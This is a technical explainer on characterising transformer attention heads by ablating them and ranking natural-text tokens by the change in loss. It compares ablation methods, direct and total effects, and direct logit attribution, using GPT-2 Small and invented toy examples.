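# Characterizing an attention head by the natural-text tokens where removing it matters most

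## What an attention head does, and why to ask it of ordinary text

An attention head is one of the repeated parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A small model has about a hundred heads and a large one has thousands. Training adjusts the numbers inside every head until the whole model predicts text well, but nobody specifies what each head should do, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow.

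One way to study an attention head is to remove it, run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, and see which predictions change most. Understanding this method requires knowing how a language model scores a prediction, what a head adds to the computation, and why ordinary text works better than prompts written for the purpose.

### From text to a loss at every token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the units that software splits text into, usually words or pieces of words. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.29335 tokens per byte for the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family, or about 3.4 bytes per token. A leading space can change how a word is split, so " Ralph" with a space in front may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". *A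 Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports attention heads that partly specialise in finishing words split this way.

The model does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the models Elhage and colleagues studied) a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

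p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. The per-token loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 nats if it was one half, and about 10.8 nats if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

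In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". Removing one head lowers the logit of "cup" from 2 to 1 and leaves the other two logits unchanged.

| Next token in the text | Logit, head intact | Probability | Loss (nats) | Logit, head removed | Probability | Loss (nats) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 | +0.45 |
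| pot | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 | −0.55 |
| sink | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.86 | −0.55 |

The head does the same thing in all three rows. Removing it raises the loss by 0.45 nats if the text continues with "cup", but lowers the loss if the text continues with "pot". So a head's effect at a token depends on the text as well as on the head, and its average effect over a corpus combines tokens where the head helps with tokens where it hurts.

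Losses in nats per token are not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer bits per byte, which they get by multiplying the loss by tokens per byte and dividing by ln 2. Nats per token is sufficient for comparisons within one model.

### The running sum, and what one head adds to it

Inside a transformer, every position in the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token at that position (and, in GPT-2, the position itself). Each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream, and at any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer holds a set of attention heads, followed by an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately.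 The heads of a layer run in parallel and each adds its own vector, so at the end:

final vector = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

After a final rescaling, a matrix called the unembedding (W_U) turns the final vector into logits. The matrix has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the further the final vector points in a token's direction, the higher that token's logit. A head can therefore raise the logit of "cup" by writing a vector that points towards "cup". It can also write a vector that has no direct effect on the logits but that a later head or MLP uses. Removing the head removes both contributions.

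Heads are the only part of the model that carries information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues split what a head does into two operations. The first settles where it attends, and goes by the name of the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"). For a position i and each position j up to and including it, the head computes a matching score from the two vectors, and softmax turns these scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. "Attending" to a token means no more than giving it a large weight. The second operation, the OV circuit (for "output" and "value"), settles what the head writes once it attends somewhere. It multiplies the vector at j by a fixed matrix W_OV. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum:

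hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that a head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". This follows from the split, because the head attends back to "keep" from either preposition and what it writes depends only on "keep".

Researchers can also test the OV circuit by itself. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspected that three heads in GPT-2 Small copy names. They took the vector at a name, passed it through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name had one of the five highest logits. It did in more than 95% of samples for these three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

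GPT-2 Small is the smallest GPT-2 model and tiny by current standards, but researchers know it better than almost any other model. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. Researchers usually number both layers and heads from zero, so L10H7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer. Wang and colleagues write the same head as 10.7.

The best-understood kind of head is the induction head, first described by Elhage and colleagues. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token after the first "cat", and raises the logit of "sat". In general, if the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head promotes [B]. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. The induction head's QK circuit matches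 the current "cat" to that record, and its OV circuit copies "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test on repeated random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

If the current token has not appeared before, an induction head puts its weight on the first token of the text and writes almost nothing. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token without changing anything, which is one reason why looking at attention weights is not enough. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the older evidence on this point, including Jain and Wallace's 2019 finding that very different attention patterns led to identical predictions. Attention patterns are useful for guessing what a head does, but testing whether the model's output depends on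 the head requires intervening on it.

### What a template can show

Interfering with a head requires text to run the model on, and for years the natural choice was a set of prompts built for one task. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), introduced by Wang and colleagues. Each prompt names two people and then mentions one of them again, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

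Templates are popular for good reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, notes that the answer is easy to score because it is a single token, and that the prompts vary only along dimensions the experimenter controls. An experimenter can also swap one name for another and leave everything else unchanged, which is rarely possible in ordinary text.

All 15 IOI templates end on the word "to", and the next token is always a person's name. Every score therefore measures a head's influence on predicting a name after "to", in a sentence with two people in it. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that take part in this task. We learn almost nothing from it about the model's other 118 heads, so we can't conclude that they do little.

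The 26 heads are also less well understood than they seem. Testing a head on one template can't show whether it does the same thing on other text, or whether that behaviour is part of something broader. Wang and colleagues noticed this when they found induction heads playing an unexpected role in their circuit. Another head, L10H7, lowers the score of the correct name in IOI. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) gave a broader explanation of it in *Copy Suppression*, but only when they studied it on web text.

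### Which ordinary text

In practice, "ordinary text" means a sample from one of the large datasets used to train language models. Three appear repeatedly in work on attention heads.

OpenWebText is the usual choice for GPT-2 because it resembles the text that GPT-2's heads were trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, which it never released. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes WebText as a collection of web pages, excluding Wikipedia, that were linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's measure of approval). *OpenWebText* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) is an open replication. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) lists its size as 8,013,769 documents and 38 GB, after filters removed near-duplicates, pages not in English and documents under 128 tokens.

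The Pile is broader. Gao and colleagues assembled 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages have the largest weight in the mixture, at 18%, but biomedical papers make up 14%, arXiv papers 9% and GitHub code almost 8%. It also includes court opinions, film subtitles and the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages. FineWeb-Edu, the newest of the three, is narrower. Penedo and colleagues ran a classifier over 15 trillion tokens of web text and kept the 1.3 trillion that it rated as highly educational.

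The choice of corpus affects how much a head appears to do. Elhage and colleagues found heads in small models that help with LaTeX, the markup language of mathematical papers, and with the escape codes of web pages. Such heads are useful often in the Pile and much less often in OpenWebText. A head that works only on French would appear to do nothing in a corpus with French filtered out. Ordinary text can therefore miss some of what heads do, but it misses much less than 15 templates would, and the person who picks the corpus doesn't have to guess the head's function in advance.

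### The procedure in five steps

1. Sample text. Draw documents at random from the corpus, run the intact model over them and record the loss at every token. Neighbouring tokens in one document are not independent, and a single repetitive page can supply a great many similar cases. When Olsson and colleagues compared models by their per-token losses, they took 10,000 tokens, each from a different sequence, which avoids the trouble at the price of many more documents.

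2. Ablate the head. Run the model again on the same text, but replace the head's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the head's average output.

3. Score every token. Subtract the intact loss from the ablated loss. The result is the ablation effect, the last column of the table above. A positive number means that the head helps at that token.

4. Rank the tokens by their effect. The top of the list holds the places where the model needed the head most, and the bottom holds the places where it would have done better without it. Keep the whole distribution as well as the two ends.

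5. Read and test. Read the most affected contexts, write down what they have in common, and then check that description on text that played no part in suggesting it. Part of the check is to ask how much of the head's total effect the description covers.

Scoring every head in GPT-2 Small takes little compute: 145 runs over the sample, one with the model intact and one with each head removed. A million-token sample gives a million scores for each head, compared with one from an IOI prompt.

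Much published work averages those scores in one way or another. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates groups of heads on 10,000 FineWeb-Edu documents and averages the rise in loss at each position in the document. This shows whether the heads matter early or late in a text, which was the question there, but not in which contexts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives a finer breakdown for a signal about position that a cluster of heads writes jointly. Removing the signal raised the loss by 0.0117 nats on average, but by 0.028 for tokens inside a number and 0.002 for punctuation, and it lowered the loss by 0.006 for the later pieces of a split word. The average hides both the concentration on numbers and the change of sign. However, the experimenters had to pick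 those categories before they looked. Ranking individual tokens lets readers see the contexts first and then choose the categories themselves.

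## Removing a head and measuring the change at every token

Every head adds its output to a running sum that later layers take as input. Ablating a head therefore requires choosing a replacement for its output, even if that is only a vector of zeros. The choice affects how important the head appears, and it can also determine which tokens rank highest.

### What to put in the head's place

Let h be the vector that a head adds at some position, and a the vector that replaces it. Zero ablation sets a to zero. This needs no data and takes one line of code, but the later layers were trained with the head present. If a head writes roughly the same vector at every token, the later layers depend on that vector as they would on a fixed bias. Removing it can damage predictions everywhere, even though a constant vector carries no information about the text.

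Mean ablation sets a to the head's average output over some sample of text, which keeps the constant part and removes the variation. The choice of sample affects what the ablation tests. In the indirect object prompts from the previous section, the next token is always a name. A name-copying head's average output over those prompts probably still raises the logits of names in general, so ablating with that average tests only whether the head picks the right name. An average over web text would test whether the head promotes names at all. For a profile on ordinary text, an average over the same corpus is the natural choice. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) averaged over the batch they were scoring, which was 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile.

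The mean can also be a vector that the head never writes. If a head writes one of two very different vectors, the mean lies somewhere between them, and the later layers have to process an input unlike any they received in training.

Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its output on another text, chosen at random. The head does produce such vectors, but each one carries information about the wrong text and may contradict what the rest of the model has computed about the right one. The score at a token also depends on which text is drawn, so a stable ranking needs several draws per token.

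Optimal ablation, the newest of the four, uses the constant vector that does the least damage on average. That vector can still lie outside the head's usual range, because nothing restricts the search to vectors the head produces.

These choices can give very different results, as a hypothetical head shows. In a corpus where 90% of documents use American spelling and the rest use British, the next token is "color" in American documents and "colour" in British ones. The head writes the value 3 along one direction in American documents and 1 in British ones. Later layers use this value, v, to make the logit of "color" exceed that of "colour" by 4 × (v − 2), which is +4 in American documents and −4 in British ones. With the head intact, the loss is 0.018 nats in both kinds of document.

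| Replacement | Value written | Lead of "color" | Rise in loss at "color" | Rise in loss at "colour" | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −8 | +7.98 | −0.02 | +7.18 |
| Resample (averaged over draws) | 3 or 1 | +4 or −4 | +0.40 | +3.60 | +0.72 |
| Mean | 2.8 | +3.2 | +0.02 | +3.22 | +0.34 |
| Optimal | 2.55 | +2.2 | +0.09 | +2.28 | +0.31 |

All four replacements destroy the information about which spelling the document uses, but their average effects vary by a factor of more than 20. The rankings also differ, with the American tokens at the top under zero ablation and the British ones at the top under the other three. Mean and optimal ablation have little effect on tokens where the head's output is close to usual, so the contexts they affect most tend to be those where the head does something unusual. A ranking by zero ablation mixes those contexts with every context where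 later layers depend on the usual output.

Another option for templated prompts is counterfactual ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. The two prompts are mostly identical, so the replacement fits its surroundings well. But someone has to construct the matched prompt, and for a random sentence from a web page it is rarely clear what that prompt should be.

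### The case for the optimal constant

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the premise that an ablation should measure how well the model could have done without the component. The value that replaces the component's output must then be independent of the current input, or the component is still partly there. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this condition, but counterfactual ablation does not, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original.

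Li and Janson then distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, which can lead the later layers to treat the text as a different text, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed. Every input-independent replacement deletes the same information, so any difference in damage between two of them must come from spoofing, and the fairest replacement is the one that does the least damage.

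For a constant a, let g(a) be the expected loss over the chosen inputs when a replaces the component's output. The optimal constant is

a* = the a that minimises g(a)

No input-independent replacement, even a random one, has a lower expected loss than a*. If the replacement is a random vector A, as in resample ablation, its expected loss is the average of g(A) over the draws. Since g(A) is at least g(a*) on every draw, so is the average.

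In the spelling example, the optimal constant leads the model to give "color" a probability of 90%, the best possible prediction without knowing the document's spelling. The rise of 0.31 nats comes from lacking that information. The remaining 6.9 nats under zero ablation come from spoofing.

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the result on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, measuring damage by how far the ablated model's predictions moved from the intact model's. For the median component (attention heads and MLPs together), the optimal-ablation effect was 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resample effect and 11.1% of the zero effect. By their argument, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation score and almost nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score were due to spoofing.

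They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared the rankings with the one from counterfactual ablation, which is the most careful of the older methods when it is available. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero. Zero ablation has a serious flaw, since it gets the order of the components wrong as well as the sizes of their effects. Mean ablation exaggerates the effects but keeps the order fairly well.

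A second, less direct piece of evidence starts from the work of Wang and colleagues, who had identified by hand the connections inside GPT-2 Small that perform the task. Li and Janson ablated everything outside this circuit and asked how much an automatic search could improve on it. The best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than the manual one under optimal ablation, while under the older methods, circuits with fewer connections did 84–85% less. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing by the ablated parts had made the manual circuit look much worse than it was. That follows only if the manual circuit is close to right, which they support by pointing to the care that went into it.

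These results are averages over one template, so they don't show how much the top of a head's list on web text would change if the optimal constant replaced the mean. Because a* minimises only the average damage, it can still spoof badly at particular tokens. It also takes more work, since each head needs its own constant, preferably fitted on documents other than those being scored. Mean ablation over the corpus is a reasonable default. A quick check is to fit the optimal constant for the few heads under close study and see whether the same contexts stay at the top.

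### Direct and total effect

With the replacement chosen, the ablation effect at a token follows from two probabilities. Let y be the token that actually comes next, p(y) its probability in the intact model and q(y) its probability in the ablated one. Then

ablation effect = (−ln q(y)) − (−ln p(y)) = ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Halving the correct token's probability therefore always gives an effect of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whatever the probability was to begin with.

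The ablated probability q depends on which later computations the replacement affects. For the total effect, a replaces h inside the model and every later layer recomputes with the altered sum. This captures everything the head does, including its effects through other components. It also captures how those components react to the head's removal, and some of these reactions make up for the missing head (self-repair).

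For the direct effect, the later layers run exactly as before, and the swap happens only at the very end. The final vector r is a sum in which h is one term, so the calculation is short:

1. Run the intact model and keep r and h.
2. Compute r′ = r − h + a.
3. Apply the final rescaling and the unembedding to r′, and take the softmax to get q.

If a is the head's mean output, this is direct-effect mean ablation. The final rescaling divides the vector by a measure of its size, which changes slightly when a replaces h. Recomputing this divisor gives the effect on the model as it is. Holding the divisor fixed instead makes the change in logits exactly proportional to W_U(a − h), which is closely related to direct logit attribution.

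The swap is easy to run in the wrong direction. Putting the mean in during the forward pass and restoring the original output at the end leaves only the indirect effect, the part that travels through later layers. Gould and colleagues describe this second procedure but call it direct-effect mean ablation. That is probably a slip in the text, so the three steps above are a better guide for reimplementing the method. The direct and indirect effects don't generally add up to the total, because the rescaling and the softmax are not linear.

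Which effect to use depends partly on the head's layer. McDougall and colleagues found small direct effects for nearly all heads in the first nine layers of GPT-2 Small and much larger ones in the last three. An early head mostly produces information that later components use, so a ranking by direct effect would miss most of its effect. For L10H7, in the second-to-last layer, they found that most of the effect on the loss was direct, which justified studying only the direct path.

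Olsson and colleagues used a version between the two. Their "pattern-preserving" ablation removes the head's contribution to what later heads write but doesn't change where those heads attend. It largely misses the earlier head of an induction pair, because the frozen attention patterns keep the induction head attending to the right place even after the earlier head is removed.

### Running it, and what it costs

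The procedure below computes both effects for every head. The array `a` holds the replacement vectors, one per head, computed beforehand.

```
for batch in corpus:
    logits, cache = run(model, batch)              # intact pass
    base = loss_per_token(logits, batch)

    for head in heads:                             # direct effects
        r = cache.final - cache.out[head] + a[head]
        new = unembed(rescale(r))
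        direct[head] = loss_per_token(new, batch) - base

    for head in heads:                             # total effects
        new = run(model, batch, replace={head: a[head]})
        total[head] = loss_per_token(new, batch) - base
```

Measuring total effects takes one extra forward pass per head. Direct effects need no extra passes, because the intact pass already supplies every head's output, but each head still needs a separate unembedding computation. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding accounts for about a third of the arithmetic in a full pass, so computing all the direct effects takes about a third as much arithmetic as computing all the total effects. The saving is greater in large models, where the unembedding is a much smaller share of the work. Starting each ablated run at the layer of the removed head makes total effects faster to compute, because nothing before that layer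 changes.

Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to measure the total effect of every head scales as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, because each pass takes compute proportional to N and the number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33. Ablating every head in a model with a thousand times the parameters therefore takes about ten thousand times as much compute.

Storage is a smaller problem. For GPT-2 Small, one number per token and head over a million tokens comes to 144 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. Keeping the whole ablated distribution would take about 50,000 times as much space, so any score that uses it has to be computed inside the ablation loop.

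### Four scores for one token

The ablation effect defined above is the signed change in loss. Researchers also use three other scores, which can rank the same tokens very differently.

The absolute change in loss drops the sign, so a token where the head hurts counts as much as a token where it helps. KL divergence compares the two whole distributions:

KL = Σᵢ p(i) · ln( p(i) / q(i) )

The term inside the sum is what the head's ablation effect would have been if token i had come next. KL divergence is therefore the average ablation effect over possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probability for each one. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on which token actually came next. The fourth score is the change in the correct token's logit, which doesn't depend on the other tokens' logits.

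In the invented cases below, all changes run from intact to ablated. The first two assume that only the correct token's logit moves.

| What ablation does | Signed loss change | Absolute loss change | KL divergence | Change in correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | +0.693 | 0.693 | 0.044 | −0.81 |
| Correct token falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 | +0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | −0.69 |
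| Correct token stays at 0.30; two wrong tokens at 0.50 and 0.20 swap places | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Correct token (0.30) loses 1 from its logit, a wrong token (0.60) loses 3 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.00 |

Removing the head raises the loss by 0.693 nats in both of the first two rows, because the correct token's probability halves in each. KL divergence is about 230 times smaller in the second row, because the intact model gave the correct token only one chance in a thousand, and halving that hardly changes the distribution. Whether loss should score the two rows equally depends on what the score is for. A head that keeps rare words possible would be useful at tokens like the one in the second row. But a ranking by loss can also fill up with surprising tokens where the head barely changed the model's prediction.

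McDougall and colleagues discuss this weakness of KL divergence and found signs of it when they tested a partial ablation of L10H7 on OpenWebText. Tokens with almost no KL divergence but a noticeable change in loss were more common than the reverse. They still preferred KL divergence for measuring how much of the head's behaviour an explanation covers, partly because a KL divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical. The share of L10H7's behaviour that their explanation covers depends a good deal on which score they use.

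In the third row, removing the head changes which of two wrong tokens the model prefers, but the loss stays the same because neither token came next. Over a large corpus, one of them sometimes will come next, so the head's function should eventually show up in the loss, though with more noise than in KL divergence.

In the last row, removing the head lowers the correct token's logit but lowers a competitor's logit by more, so the loss falls. The head was hurting the prediction, although the change in the correct token's logit alone would suggest it was helping. The logit score takes less computation, because with the final rescaling held fixed, the direct effect on one logit requires a single dot product per head instead of a full unembedding. It also allows comparisons between heads at the same token. Gould and colleagues used it to pick out the tokens where their chosen head supported the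 correct logit more than any other head did, and they separately collected the tokens where ablating that head raised the loss.

The sign of each score matters most when the scores are added up, because helpful and harmful effects cancel. A head that changes many predictions can therefore have an average effect near zero. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, are harmful on the majority of tokens even though their average effect is beneficial.

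The signed change in loss is the obvious score to rank tokens by when finding out what a head is good for, because removing the head raises the loss where the head helps and lowers it where the head harms. KL divergence is better for measuring how much of the head's activity a description covers, since help and harm can't cancel out in it. Recording both in the same run takes little extra compute.

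### Where the per-token view came from

Olsson and colleagues brought per-token losses into the study of attention heads in 2022, although they were studying training rather than individual heads. Two networks can have very different parameters and still behave alike, so it makes sense to compare their predictions. They represented each model as a list of the log-probabilities it gave to 10,000 fixed tokens, an idea they trace to earlier work by Erhan and colleagues and to the mathematical practice of treating a function as a long list of its values. They computed this list for dozens of snapshots saved during each model's training, then used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to plot how each model's behaviour changed.

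The plots turned sharply at one point early in training, when induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers compared the loss on each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the turn. Most of the changes were at repeated sequences. The model became much better at predicting the last piece of " The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first " Mrs Potter", because " Mrs" had been followed by " Dursley" both times before. The researchers acknowledge that one passage is weak evidence, but a mechanism that copies earlier sequences would produce both changes.

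The researchers then ran more than 50,000 ablations, covering the heads of small models with one to six layers at many points in training. For each ablation, they zeroed one head's output and evaluated the model on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of over 250 billion token predictions. They did not do this for their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

Each ablation gave a list of 10,000 changes in loss, one per sampled token. Olsson and colleagues multiplied this list, entry by entry, with the list of changes that training had produced across the turn, then added up the products. The sum was negative for induction heads, meaning that removing them undid what the model had learned at that point, on the same tokens. Unlike an average, the sum depends on which tokens a head affects, so two heads with equal average effects on different tokens would get different results.

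They also measured how each ablation changed the model's in-context learning score, the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th. Removing most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Their explanation is that the model can predict some tokens in two ways, from general knowledge of the language or by copying from earlier in the passage. When an ablation damages the first, the model relies more on the second, so the gap between early and late tokens widens even though the model as a whole has got worse. Any score based on a difference between groups of tokens can mislead in this way, and the way to catch it is to look at the individual losses.

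Researchers have not settled on one method since then. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, from October 2026, uses mean ablation on models of up to 3 billion parameters, following a protocol that Yin and Steinhardt published in 2025. It removes between 1% and 20% of heads at a time, chosen by their scores on separate tests. The damage from removing induction heads grew with a token's position in the document. The damage from removing function-vector heads, which carry information about the task from examples in the prompt, soon levelled off.

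Zero ablation is also still in use. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) trained four-layer transformers to look up a string with the help of a selector token. Zeroing the head L0H3 partway through learning raised the loss by 1.72 nats, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. By Li and Janson's inequality, optimal ablation of L0H3 would raise the loss by at most 1.72 nats, and possibly by much less. Such a large lead in a tiny model may well hold under a different replacement, but the rank correlation of 0.590 that Li and Janson report for zero ablation is a reason to check.

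## Direct logit attribution and why it can disagree with ablation

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head directly raised or lowered the logit of the token that came next. It takes one dot product per head and needs no replacement vector or second run of the model. On many tokens it disagrees with the total effect of ablation, and finding out why often shows how the head works.

### From a head's output to a token's logit

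The final rescaling in GPT-2, called LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the final vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation S. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Only the division is non-linear, so we can fold everything else into the unembedding. Let uₜ be the unembedding vector of token t after this folding, and r the final vector. Then

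logit(t) = (uₜ · r) / S + bₜ

where bₜ is a constant for each token. Since r is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs, the dot product splits into the same terms. The term for a head with output h is (uₜ · h) / S. Strictly, S depends on h as well, because h is part of r. Direct logit attribution ignores this and freezes S at its value in the intact run, so that the terms add up exactly.

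One correction remains. A head can raise all 50,000 logits by the same amount, which changes no probability but would count as support for whichever token came next. To remove this shared part, subtract ū, the average of the uₜ over the vocabulary:

attribution(h, t) = (uₜ − ū) · h / S

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) centres the logits for this reason, and *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) includes the same subtraction in the formula. A difference between two logits, such as those of the right and wrong names, needs no centring because ū cancels.

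An invented model has two-dimensional vectors and a final rescaling that only divides by S. The text is again "She poured the tea into the", S is 2, and one head writes h = (1, 4).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Uncentred score | Centred vector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (3, 1) | 3.5 | (2, 0) | +1.0 |
| pot | (1, 1) | 2.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| sink | (−1, 1) | 1.5 | (−2, 0) | −1.0 |

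Without centring, the head seems to support all three tokens. In fact it favours "cup" over "sink" and is neutral about "pot".

The attribution also splits over the tokens the head attends to, because h is a weighted sum over them:

attribution(h, t) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (uₜ − ū) · W_OV · xⱼ / S

Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.6 on "tea", where its OV circuit gives (2, 4), and 0.4 on "poured", where it gives (−0.5, 4). The weighted sum is (1, 4). "Tea" contributes +1.2 to the attribution for "cup", and "poured" contributes −0.2. This split helps when reading a ranked list because it shows which earlier position the support came from. It identifies a position rather than a word, because by the later layers the vector at "tea" also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other words.

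### Ranking every token for every head in one pass

Ranking tokens on web text takes one run of the intact model. At every position, we save each head's output and S, then take the dot product of the output with the centred vector of the token that came next. In GPT-2 Small, this means 144 dot products of 768 numbers each per position, about a thousandth of the arithmetic in the forward pass. Sorting the results for one head gives that head's list.

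In the invented model, only the first coordinate of a head's output affects the attribution. Here are three positions and two heads:

| Next token | S | Head A writes | Head A's attribution | Head B writes | Head B's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cup | 4 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| sink | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

Head A's list has the rows in order from first to last, and head B's has them in reverse order. Head A writes the same value in the first two rows, but its score is half as large in the second because the final vector is larger there, so the same value changes the logits less.

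Attributions are measured in logits, so ranking tokens by attribution differs from ranking them by change in loss. If removing a head lowers only the correct token's logit, by 1, the loss rises by 0.93 nats if that token's probability was 0.1, but by only 0.017 nats if it was 0.99. A ranking by attribution can therefore put tokens at the top that the model would predict confidently even without the head. The remaining disagreements come from what happens between the head and the output.

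### Heads that act through later layers

Removing the earlier head of an induction pair breaks the prediction, but that head's direct logit attribution for the predicted token can be zero because its output doesn't have to raise that token's logit directly.

Most early heads probably have this problem to some degree, because a model does not keep its intermediate results in the form that the unembedding reads. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and tested how well a written direction survives to the end. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Oskin also tested pairs of components in the middle of the model, where one reads what the other wrote. Scoring the writing component through the unembedding gave a correlation of −0.02 with the reading component's response,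 which would suggest the two are unconnected. Scoring both sides in terms of the reading component's layer gave +0.28.

In the early layers of the models that Rushing and Nanda tested, removing a head often lowered the correct token's logit by more than the head's direct attribution. They call this breakage, because later components work worse without the head. A low attribution is therefore no evidence that an early head is unimportant. A high attribution isn't reliable evidence of importance either, because a vector that later components use may happen to align with some token's unembedding vector.

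### Output that later heads erase

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components free up space in the residual stream by removing what earlier ones wrote. A head whose output is removed this way can still have a large attribution, because the formula includes everything the head writes, even what later components remove.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. To track a head's output b inside another vector a, they used the projection ratio

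PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

which is 1 if a contains all of b and 0 if it contains none. For the head L0H2, the ratio between the residual stream and the head's output stayed near 1 through the first two layers. After the attention heads of the third layer it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed 90.7% of its output at the median.

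The six heads' outputs could point opposite to L0H2's by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that these heads copy from, leaving the rest of the stream alone. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, which shows that the six heads erase L0H2's output because they read it.

They then compared the attributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads on 30 samples of training text, using the difference in logits between the model's two most likely next tokens at each position. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The two attributions had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to contribute.

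The most telling test used four prompts written to make the method give misleading results. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top". L0H2 has a substantial attribution towards "bottom", but this barely changed when the researchers fed the head activations from 300 unrelated texts instead. The head writes in roughly that direction whatever the text is, so its attribution isn't evidence that it helped work out the answer. The same treatment drastically changed the attributions of four other high-scoring heads.

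Mean ablation would not have attributed this to L0H2, since replacing a nearly constant output with its average changes very little. Subtracting the head's average output from h before taking the dot product corrects direct logit attribution in the same way. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution averages out, and combining attribution with patching. Subtracting the average does not help when a head's output varies with the text and later heads erase it.

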